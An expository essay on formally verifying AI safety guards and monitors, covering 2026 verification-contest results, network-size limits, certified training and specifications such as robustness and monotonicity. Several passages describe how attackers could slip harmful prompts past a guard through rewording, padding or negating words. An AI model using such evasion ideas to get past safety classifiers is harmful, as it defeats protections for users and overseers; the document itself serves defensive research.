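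A guard with a fixed window, such as Llama Prompt Guard 2, is not subject to the most extreme of these results. It has a finite number of possible inputs, so the question is decidable in principle, although there are too many inputs to check one by one. The theorems also apply only to methods that are guaranteed to give an answer every time. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing transformer verifiers are incomplete, so the theorems do not cover them. These verifiers can still prove useful properties of a particular guard.

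## How large a network can be verified in 2026

Some guards have a few thousand parameters and others have billions, so the first premise depends on how large a network can be verified. The best measurements come from the yearly contest of network verifiers. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the July 2026 round, in which thirteen tools tried to settle 3,373 problems in the main track.

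Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. A tool settles the problem by proving that the network meets the specification or by finding a counterexample. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The results therefore show what a tool can do in minutes on modest hardware, and a developer who allowed more time could settle somewhat harder problems.

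### 138 million parameters and 76,000 parameters

The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on nine of the 24 groups of problems. "Inputs" means how many numbers the network takes in.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
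| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
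| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network in the contest, VGG-16, is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Most took between 9 and 26 seconds, and three took about 18 minutes each. The two vision transformers have almost 2,000 times fewer parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of their 200 problems.

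The VGG-16 properties require the classification to stay the same when certain pixels change, from a single pixel in some properties to all 150,528 colour values in others. In the transformer problems, all 3,072 colour values of a small image can change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. A person cannot see such a change, but it makes every input uncertain at once.

The 61.5 percent figure is a success rate on hard cases, and the rate over all images would be different. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the transformer problems, had removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample, as well as those that plain CROWN could easily prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, each in a second or two. That result is doubtful, because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest and almost none of these problems has a known counterexample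 that would expose a false proof.

A tool can also settle a high share of problems while proving few or none. α,β-CROWN settled 80 percent of the traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples. It settled 152 of 180 problems about small image classifiers, with 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs. For someone who wants to certify a guard, the number in the "Proved" column matters more than the share settled.

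Verification tools have become faster on older problems. In 2017, Reluplex took days on a single ACAS Xu property. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the set of inputs instead of splitting on ReLUs. Cutting every input's range in half gives four boxes for two inputs and 2³⁰⁷² boxes for 3,072. The lattice networks in the table take only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 problems even though the largest network has 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are zero, so the network is effectively smaller than it sounds. The image generators take five inputs, and the winning tool settled 20 of 21 problems even though some of the generators contain transformer layers, which are difficult to bound.

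For a fixed number of inputs, the number of unstable units depends on the size of the set. One group of 100 problems involves checking that a network that recognises objects in a room gives the same answer when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and three tools settled 99 of the problems. A proof about such a tiny movement may be of little use to a robot's owner, and developers of guards face the same trade-off between sets that a verifier can handle and sets that matter.

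Unstable units can make one network harder to verify than another that computes exactly the same function. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input z that lies between 1 and 3. It is always on, and its output is simply z. The following expression has the same value:

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

But each of its two units can be on or off, so the verifier now has to consider separate cases. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites networks in a similar way, turning stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. The contest included 120 problems made from the rewritten networks and their originals. The two best tools settled all of them, PyRAT (in third place overall) settled 94, and a newer tool called Bright settled 82. A developer could try the opposite and look for a version of a guard with fewer unstable units.

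A tiny network can also be hard to verify. One group of 80 problems uses a network with 275 parameters and six inputs, which combines a drone controller with a function meant to show that the drone stays stable. Only two of the thirteen tools proved any of these properties. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and no proofs.

Depth makes verification harder because errors in the limits computed for one layer carry into the next. Vorobyov and Ilyushin incidentally measured this effect when they adapted CROWN to run on two GPUs. Their version used plain intervals for some of the limits inside the network, and they compared its final limits with those of ordinary CROWN. For a network with two layers of 256 units, the results agreed to within a ten-millionth. With four layers they differed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. All the limits were sound, but those for six layers were too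 loose to prove anything of interest.

The worst cases from complexity theory hardly appear in the contest. One group of 100 networks encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, in much the same way as the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools settled all 100, and α,β-CROWN usually needed less than a second. Random formulas of this size are evidently not among the worst cases, so NP-completeness alone is not evidence that a particular guard is too hard to verify.

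### The price of training for verifiability

A developer who controls the training can make a network easier to verify. The usual approach, certified training, includes interval bounds in the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used a recent version of this approach to train six image classifiers for the 2026 contest, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

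In the results below, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no alteration of the stated size changes the network's answer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of object and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Images and largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
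| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The same design of network classifies 83.54 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly when Kaulen trains it for changes of 2/255, but only 57.19 percent when he trains it for changes of 8/255. The proofs for 8/255 cover a larger set of changes to each image, but they hold for just 35.49 percent of the images.

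At 2/255, the wide network is slightly more accurate, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower and more than twice as many of its verification problems time out. A timeout leaves open whether the network is robust on that image. If it were robust on every image that timed out, its certified accuracy would be about 74.6 percent instead of 60.28 percent. The wide network might therefore be the more robust of the two, but finding out would require solving the problems that timed out.

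Timeouts are much rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the sets of inputs are larger. This is probably because training for larger changes keeps more units stable, though it reduces accuracy. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out, using about 35 days of computing without a verdict. Kaulen describes verification time as a major bottleneck to progress in this kind of training. The contest used 60 problems from these networks, selected to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

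These figures come from image classifiers with many layers, and a guard's head with one or two layers may lose much less accuracy. But guards have little accuracy to spare. Anthropic's probe-based system refuses 0.05 percent of real traffic, so wrongly refusing another 1 percent of that traffic would multiply its refusals by about 20.

### The ranking, and a verifier written with Claude Code

A tool earns ten points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool in each group of problems gets 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible score in the main track.

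| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of all the problems. SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any branch and bound. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but little more than a quarter as many proofs. Branch and bound is thus responsible for a large part of what verifiers can now prove.

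Second place went to vibecheck, a tool that did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes with a GPU-based branch and bound that its developers describe as "maybe new". Its score was 97 percent of that of the winner, α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. More than half of the gap came from the traffic-sign problems, where vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

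Bak is also one of the organisers and proposed several of the problem groups, including VGG-16. That calls for some caution, though the organisers scored all tools automatically and published the result files. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older hand-written tool, which came eleventh.

Verifiers often fail for mundane reasons, such as not supporting an operation the network uses. If two people with a coding agent can build a competitive verifier in two months, as they did with Vibecheck, a company could plausibly build one for the exact design of its own guard. The underlying mathematical problem would be no easier, however. Vibecheck proved 111 of the 200 vision-transformer properties, fewer than α,β-CROWN.

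The rest of the field also changed quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists NeuralSAT in second place and PyRAT in third. According to the two reports, the same version of NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026, partly because it lost points for wrong answers. Over the same period, the main track grew from 16 groups of problems to 24.

### More memory for larger networks

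A verifier needs much more memory than the network it verifies. CROWN keeps large matrices for its backward pass in addition to the weights, and standard implementations need all of this on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that developers use to train large models on several GPUs, and tested both on two GPUs.

The first is tensor parallelism, which splits the multiplication in each layer between the GPUs. They tried it on a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, for inputs that could each change by 0.01. Peak memory use fell from 26.8 gigabytes on a single GPU to 13.5 on each of two. They measured only memory use and did not prove any property of the network. The technique caused the loose limits in deeper networks described above, because computing exact inner limits would have required too much communication between the GPUs.

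With the second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights. The GPUs assemble each layer when they need it, then discard the assembled copy. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. For wide networks with four or eight layers, peak memory per GPU fell by 34 to 39 percent.

Neither result helps much once branch and bound begins. α,β-CROWN then stores an adjustable slope for each unstable unit in each of the thousands of cases it processes together. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between GPUs saved no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran one of the contest's vision transformers. Its weights fit in 0.3 megabytes, but it needed about 1,020 megabytes on each GPU for only 78 cases. They conclude that future work should divide the slopes between GPUs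 instead.

The 12 billion parameters of Llama Guard 4 would take up 48 gigabytes at the usual precision of four bytes each. That would fill one of the GPUs used in these experiments, leaving no memory for the verifier to compute limits. More GPUs would solve the storage problem, but the limits would still become looser with every layer.

### Transformers that classify text

Guards that read text are transformers, so the closest available comparison is the work on verifying text classifiers. Liu and colleagues, who get tighter limits on products by placing a ReLU between two planes, tested classifiers with one, two, three and six layers. Each layer works with vectors of 512 numbers, so the six-layer classifier has roughly 9 million weights, not counting word embeddings. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers.

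The specification lets the vector for one word vary while all other words stay fixed, as long as the changes to the numbers in that vector add up to no more than a given radius. The verifier searches for the largest radius for which it can prove that the label stays the same. With one layer, the new method and the best earlier one performed about equally. With six layers, the new method proved radii up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times as large. Better handling of products therefore helps most in deeper networks, where errors grow through more layers.

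These results improve on a method that had become very imprecise at six layers, and the proofs still concern a single word. The radii may also be too small to contain a real synonym, whose vector may be far from the original word's.

Researchers also often simplify their test networks. Liu and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in the normalisation layers of their standard classifiers. The designers of the contest's vision transformers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because its averages are then fixed. Both choices remove an operation that is hard to bound, but a developer who wants to verify an existing guard cannot do the same without changing the guard.

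Work on verifying larger language models has started. Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team. Its stated aim is an abstract domain for large GPT models, which is a way to represent sets of values inside them, as zonotopes do for smaller networks.

### Where the guards fall on this scale

The first premise holds for the smallest guards and for the last layers of larger ones. If verifying a guard means verifying all of it, the premise fails for almost every guard that reads text.

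| Guard or part of a guard | What a verifier has to handle | Reach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, including one on 46 layers | up to 188,000 weights, no ReLUs | exact, for boxes of any size |
| Linear head, as in HaloGuard 2.0 | 2,050 parameters, no ReLUs | exact, for boxes of any size |
| Head with one ReLU layer, as in GLiGuard | about 2,000 ReLUs | exact, if the input set is small enough |
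| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | a transformer with 22 or 86 million parameters | at best very small input sets |
| Larger text guards, from GLiGuard to ShieldGemma | transformers with 0.3 to 27 billion parameters | out of reach |
| Language models used as monitors | usually billions of parameters | out of reach |
| Reward model | a language model with a small head | the head only |

A single calculation is enough to verify a linear probe or linear head, without a contest-winning tool. For 188,000 weights, a laptop finishes it in well under a second. The remaining difficulty is choosing a box that contains the activations of interest and little else.

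A head with a ReLU layer is comparable to the malware classifiers in the contest, which have up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 problems for those classifiers. GLiGuard's head is probably of similar size, with fewer inputs, so exact verification should work for a modest region around one vector. It could fail for a region that covers a whole category of harmful text, since most of the 2,000 or so units might then be unstable. Certified training of the head could make larger regions verifiable without retraining the backbone.

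Llama Prompt Guard 2 is likely to be harder to verify than VGG-16, although even its larger version has fewer parameters. Changing one pixel can leave nearly all of VGG-16's ReLUs stable, which makes the proof short, but replacing a word in a prompt replaces an entire vector, and attention passes the change on to the other tokens. The largest text classifier that Liu and colleagues built has six layers, and their proofs cover changes to one word. Prompt Guard 2 is larger, so any proof about the whole model would probably have to use an incomplete method and a very small set of inputs.

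A developer can check a short list of alternative wordings without a verifier by running the guard on every version. This check is exact, even for a guard with billions of parameters. Ten alternatives for each of five words give 100,000 texts, which a small guard can process quickly, but ten for each of 20 words give 10²⁰, too many for any guard to process. Checking that many requires a proof that covers many texts at once, which current methods cannot provide for a transformer as large as the guards in use.

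## Which properties of a guard are worth proving

A developer with a guard small enough to verify still needs a specification, and nobody can write the obvious one, that the guard flags every harmful text. In the form that verifiers accept, P would describe the harmful texts and Q would be the verdict "safe". Q is easy to write, but P would need a formula over words or vectors that separates harmful texts from harmless ones, and no such formula is known. If one were known, an application could apply it to each text directly, and there would be no need to train a classifier. A finite list of harmful texts would be a valid P, but checking the guard on that list doesn't require a verifier.

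Developers can, however, specify how a guard's verdicts should relate to each other without defining harm. For example, two prompts that differ only in a comma should get the same verdict. But consistency alone doesn't make a guard useful, since a guard that flags every text is perfectly consistent and has every single-guard property described below. A proof of consistency is therefore useful only if the guard also does well in ordinary accuracy tests.

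In the formulas below, x and x′ are inputs to a guard, each a list of numbers called features. F(x) is the guard's score for x, and the guard flags x if F(x) is at least zero.

### Local robustness

A guard is locally robust at an input x₀ if small changes to x₀ never change the verdict:

for every x′ with |x′ − x₀| ≤ ε, the verdict on x′ is the same as the verdict on x₀

Here x₀ could be the vector that a backbone computes for a request to write a phishing email, with ε large enough to include the vectors of some rewordings. Choosing a set that really contains the rewordings is a separate problem.

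A small change to a prompt should sometimes change the guard's verdict. "How do I disarm this bomb?" and "How do I arm this bomb?" differ by three letters. If their vectors lie within the chosen distance, a proof of robustness shows that the guard gives both questions the same verdict, so it must be wrong about one of them.

For the same reason, an expert may not consider a violation reported by a verifier to be a mistake. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with image classifiers. In one case, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6, but the altered digit did look like a 6. The researchers checked the violations reported for one digit classifier by hand, and their counts imply that 79 of 695, or about 11 percent, were not genuine errors. For a classifier of everyday objects,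 it was 35 of 615, or about 6 percent. The share could well be higher for guards, since people disagree more about harm than about digits.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a weaker specification, which accepted any label that at least three of nine other digit classifiers gave the original image. The number of images that α,β-CROWN proved robust rose from 294 to 307, and the share of false violations fell to about 3 percent. This doesn't work for a guard with only two labels. If both "safe" and "unsafe" are acceptable for an ambiguous text, there is nothing left to prove about it, so a developer would have to leave such texts out of the specification.

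Local robustness also covers only the neighbourhoods of selected inputs. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) points out that this gap is serious in security, where the data change over time and attackers can pick inputs unlike any in the test set.

### Global robustness

The natural extension is to require the same of every pair of nearby inputs:

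for every x and x′ with |x − x′| ≤ ε, the verdicts on x and x′ are the same

No useful guard on a continuous range of inputs can give the same verdict to every pair of nearby inputs. The verdict has to change from "safe" to "unsafe" somewhere, and two points on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore restricts the requirement to confident predictions. If the guard is confident about x, every nearby x′ must get the same verdict. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* introduces a weaker version, in which the verdicts have to match only if the guard is confident about both inputs.

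The difference shows up in a guard that takes a single number x, flags it if x is at least zero, and gives the probability of harm as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This guard is more than 75 percent confident in a flag when x is above 1.1 and in a pass when x is below −1.1. If changes of up to 1.5 count as small, the stricter version fails, because a change from 1.2 to −0.3 turns a confident flag into a pass with 57 percent confidence. The weaker version holds, because confident flags and confident passes are at least 2.2 apart.

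A low-confidence pass is enough for an attacker if the application acts on it. The weaker version is therefore useful only if the application handles uncertain verdicts differently, such as by sending them to a larger classifier. Anthropic's design, in which a probe forwards suspicious exchanges, could be adapted for this.

Until recently, these properties could be proved only for very small networks. The earlier method handled 15 ReLUs. The tool in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* has handled a network with 500 ReLUs, and inputs of up to 561 numbers. That is still fewer ReLUs than the roughly 2,000 in a head such as GLiGuard's.

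### Monotonicity and "how do I prevent"

A guard is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the score:

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features are equal, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

One property worth proving is that the guard never rates a text as safer when a feature that measures evidence of harm increases. An attacker then could not get a harmful request through by adding more harmful material to it.

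The difficulty is finding a feature that really measures evidence of harm. Suppose a developer uses the number of dangerous words, and compares these prompts:

- "How do I encrypt every file on a company's computers?"
- "How do I prevent ransomware from encrypting every file on a company's computers?"

Only the second prompt contains a dangerous word, "ransomware". If the guard's other features are the same for both prompts, monotonicity forces it to score the second at least as high as the first, even though the second is plainly more innocent. The developer could add a feature for words like "prevent" that lowers the score, but an attacker could then use such a word to lower the score of a harmful prompt, as in "How do I prevent antivirus software from spotting my ransomware?"

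Negation depends on how words combine, so one solution is to handle it before the monotone part of the network. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, using T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarise texts. They made only the feed-forward layers monotone, which process each token separately, and left the attention layers unconstrained so that they could handle negation. An attack counted as successful if it lowered a standard measure of summary quality by more than 10 percent. The success rate fell from about 69 to 19 percent, while summaries of ordinary texts became only slightly worse.

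This experiment used a summariser, and the model as a whole is not monotone. A guard could use a similar division, with an unrestricted backbone that infers what the user wants and a monotone head that scores the result. A proof would then cover the head, but testing would still be needed to check whether the backbone's features measure evidence of harm.

### Padding and single words

Some features should make no difference at all, such as spaces at the end of a prompt. For a set J of irrelevant features, the property is:

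if x and x′ differ only in features from J, the verdicts on x and x′ are the same

Added text can change the meaning of a request, so this property should not extend to padding in general, even to stop attackers from hiding a request in irrelevant text. For example, "Write an email that asks bank customers for their passwords" is a harmful request, but it becomes harmless if the user adds "This is a sample from our staff training. Explain why an assistant should refuse it."

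No useful guard can be invariant to arbitrary padding. Take any two texts, A and B, and join them. The combined text is A with padding after it and also B with padding before it, so it must get the same verdict as A and the same verdict as B. A and B must then share a verdict, so the guard has to flag everything or nothing. A developer therefore has to list the permitted padding, for example spaces and a few fixed phrases.

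A one-way version is less restrictive, because an attacker gains only from turning a flag into a pass. Chen and colleagues use such a version, which they call the high-confidence property. J here contains the features that an attacker can change cheaply:

if the guard is at least 98 percent confident in flagging x, and x′ differs from x only in features from J, then the guard also flags x′

A different approach, which they call stability, is to let a feature influence the score but limit how much:

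if x and x′ differ only in feature j, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

The toy guard from the first section had the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Changing x₁ can move its score by at most 2, and changing x₂ by at most 1.

Such a limit is useful only if it is small enough. Chen and colleagues proved a limit of 8 for the cheap features of their spam detectors. With the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, 98 percent confidence is a score of about 3.9, so a single change could still lower the score to −4.1, a probability of less than 2 percent. Their limit of 0.1 for another detector is much stronger, because a single change can raise a probability of 50 percent to at most 52.5 percent.

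A tight limit on how much each word can change a guard's score would ruin the guard, because one word often determines whether a request is harmful. "How do I make a cake?" and "How do I make a bomb?" need very different scores. The limit makes sense for features that should never determine the verdict by themselves, such as punctuation.

### Agreement between two versions

Developers compress guards to save computation and retrain them to fix mistakes. They may then want to prove that the new version still behaves like the old one:

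for every x in a set P, both versions give the same verdict

For a linear head, one calculation bounds how much rounding the weights can change the score. Suppose the head has 1,024 weights, rounding changes each by at most 0.001, and every number in the input vector lies between −1 and 1. The scores from the original and rounded heads then differ by at most 1,024 × 0.001 = 1.024, so the two heads can disagree only on inputs whose original score is within 1.024 of the threshold.

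With ReLUs, computing limits for each version separately and subtracting them works badly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* gives an example with two identical copies of a tiny network and the same input for both. The true difference is always zero, but the separate limits allow anything from −1 to 1. Earlier work on comparing networks solved this by carrying a third set of limits through the layers, for the difference itself. If the two versions have the values x and x′ at some layer, the difference after the next linear layer is:

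W₁ · (x − x′) + (W₁ − W₂) · x′ + (b₁ − b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two versions, and b₁ and b₂ are their constants. The difference stays small if it was small before and the weights have changed little, and it stays exactly zero if the two versions are identical.

But a new version is often meant to fix the old one's mistakes, and full agreement would preserve them. The property is therefore more useful on a set P where the developer trusts the old verdicts. It suits compression better than retraining, since compression is not meant to change any verdict.

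### Proofs for three security classifiers

Chen and colleagues made the most complete earlier attempt to prove properties of this kind for security classifiers. They trained three detectors, which look for websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, Twitter accounts that send spam, and spam links on Twitter. The datasets contain about 4,000, 40,000 and 423,000 examples, with 7, 15 and 25 features, respectively.

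Redundancy and the small-neighbourhood property were defined alongside monotonicity, the high-confidence property and the limits on single features. Redundancy divides the features that are easy for an attacker to change into groups, and requires the attacker to change features in more than one group to evade a confident flag. The small-neighbourhood property limits how much the score can change when all features change slightly.

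To find out which features are expensive to change, Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 offers of Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names. The researchers therefore required that the score never fall as the name gets longer, so that an attacker has to pay for a lower score.

Their detectors consist of rules, each of which adds a number to the score if certain conditions hold. Training works as follows:

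1. A solver searches for two inputs that violate a property. In their example, a mining detector gave a website with one background process a higher score than an otherwise identical website with three.
2. The training program adds a constraint that rules out this violation, and adjusts the rules to fit the data as well as possible under all the constraints so far.
3. The two steps repeat until the solver proves that no violation exists.

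This took a median of 25 minutes for the mining detectors, 29 hours for the account detectors and three days for the link detectors. XGBoost, a standard method without guarantees, took about a minute. The table compares the results.

| Detector | Properties enforced | Malicious cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining websites | none (XGBoost) | 100% | 0.3% |
| Mining websites | four together | 100% | 3.2% |
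| Spam accounts | none (XGBoost) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts | all five together | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Spam links | none (XGBoost) | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Spam links | monotonicity | 96.3% | 3.5% |
| Spam links | limits on single features | 92.9% | 3.3% |
| Spam links | high confidence | 97.6% | 5.4% |
| Spam links | small neighbourhood | 97.1% | 2.8% |

Chen and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest, which is true for spam accounts. But the mining detector with four properties raises about ten times as many false alarms, which would be a serious problem for a guard that screens ordinary conversations. Leaving out the cheap features altogether would have been worse in one respect, because a link detector without them caught only 79.9 percent of the spam.

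Two things made their task easier than it would be for a guard that reads text. Each of their features has a meaning, such as the age of an account, so they could say whether increasing it should raise or lower the score. The 1,024 numbers that a backbone passes to a head come with no such meanings. Some of their features also cost money to change, whereas the author of a prompt can change every word for free. The constraint on that attacker is that the reworded request must still get the main model to give the harmful answer.

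Malware authors face a similar restriction. They can easily add content to a program but often cannot remove any without breaking it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that a monotone detector withstands such changes if they can only raise its feature values. Conversely, it proves that any detector that withstands the changes can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features.

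Their experiments show that the results depend heavily on the choice of features. With 40 features picked because they are hard to lower, a monotone network scored 69.0 percent and an ordinary network 89.9 percent on a detection scale where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. Both withstood every attack in the test, so monotonicity provided a proof but no measurable gain in robustness. With a standard set of several thousand features, the monotone network withstood the attacks on only 71.5 percent of the malware, compared with 82.0 percent for the ordinary one. Many of those features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding other content. A guard that used proportions would have the same problem, because padding a prompt reduces the share of dangerous words in it even though it cannot reduce their number.

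Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network that uses examples of attacks to learn which features to combine. If attackers replace one system call with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same. The counts of two synonyms in a prompt would behave the same way. This network scored 93.0 percent and withstood the attacks on 96.0 percent of the malware, but it is not guaranteed to withstand substitutions missing from its examples.

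Other work on malware covers only local robustness. *Case Study* (2024) applies the verifiers NNV and nnenum to malware classifiers. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses a form of randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

### Proving a property or building it in

A developer can train a guard first and then try to prove a property of it. This works for existing guards, and a counterexample can reveal a weakness. But the property is often false, because ordinary training doesn't aim for it. Chen and colleagues found that none of the ordinary neural networks they tested was monotone in the required features. Networks they trained on violations of monotonicity were not monotone either.

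The alternative is to choose a design that guarantees monotonicity however the network is trained, so that even a large network needs no verifier for this property. A network is monotone in all its features if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease, as with ReLU, because each layer then preserves the order of its inputs. Cooper and colleagues keep the weights positive by computing each one as log(1 + eᵛ), where training can set v to any number.

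This design excludes many monotone functions. The network from the section on algorithms, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), never decreases, although one of its weights is negative. Its output is flat, then rises, then is flat again. A ReLU network without negative weights cannot reproduce this shape, because once its output starts to rise, it can never level off. That may explain part of the loss of accuracy. On spam accounts, a network without negative weights caught 78.3 percent, compared with 86.4 percent for an ordinary network. Decision trees that guarantee monotonicity in a different way caught 86.7 percent, almost as many as unrestricted trees, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the design.

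For robustness, the corresponding design limits the network's Lipschitz constant. This is a number K such that, for every x and x′:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ K · |x − x′|

A linear layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which a developer can compute from its weights, and ReLUs never stretch them. Multiplying the factors of all layers gives a valid K. For a head with two linear layers whose factors are 2 and 1.5, this gives K = 3. An input with a score of 6 then provably keeps its verdict under every change of length less than 6/3 = 2. This distance is called a certified radius of the input.

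The calculation is quick and covers every input, but the product is accurate only if every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. This rarely happens, so the computed K is often much too large and the radius too small. Training can lower K, but a guard with a low K can't give very different scores to similar vectors, as it would need to for "arm" and "disarm" if their vectors were close. According to Chen and colleagues, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson keeps the global Lipschitz constant small and lets the network abstain where its prediction is not robust. A guard could send those cases to a larger classifier.

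### Specifications that compare several runs

Local robustness concerns a single run of a guard, because the verdict on x₀ is already known. Monotonicity compares two runs of the same guard, and version agreement compares runs of two different guards. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, could not express such comparisons directly because it assumed one network with one input and one output.

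Researchers got around this by merging several networks into one file. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes two drawbacks: the developer verifies a different file from the one in use, and the verifier can no longer share information between copies of the same network.

Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced VNN-LIB 2.0 on the field's mailing list, Google Groups' *vnn-list*, on 14 December 2025. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its exact rules. A specification can now declare several networks and state how they are related. To prove that a guard is monotone in its first feature, a developer would write:

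1. Network f has input A and output B.
2. Network f-copy is "equal-to" f, and has input C and output D.
3. The first number in A is at most the first number in C, and all other numbers in A and C are equal.
4. B is greater than D.

These lines describe a violation, so a verdict of UNSAT means the guard is monotone in that feature over the specified input range. For version agreement, the developer declares the second network "isomorphic-to" the first, meaning it has the same structure but may have different weights. The specification then requires the inputs to be equal, with one output above the threshold and the other below it. The two labels allow a verifier to reuse limits from one network for the other. Specifications can also refer to values inside a network, such as the vector that a backbone passes to a head.

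Verifiers do not yet fully support VNN-LIB 2.0. In the 2026 contest, every group of problems in the main track came with a version in that language, but Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back on version 1.0 for constructs they did not support. The contest includes some monotonicity problems, such as those for networks with up to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Those properties are local and concern shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given point. A global proof for a guard would be harder. For a head like GLiGuard's, two runs together contain about 4,000 ReLUs, and most of them may be unstable if the specification covers all possible inputs.

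## Turning changes of wording into sets a verifier can check

A proof of local robustness needs a set of inputs. For an image, this set is easy to choose because any slight change in brightness gives a valid image that looks the same, so a small box around the image contains only images with the same content. Choosing a set is harder for text. A guard turns words into vectors, but almost every point between two word vectors corresponds to no word, and a small edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, generated variants of medical questions but had to leave out negation, because it turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

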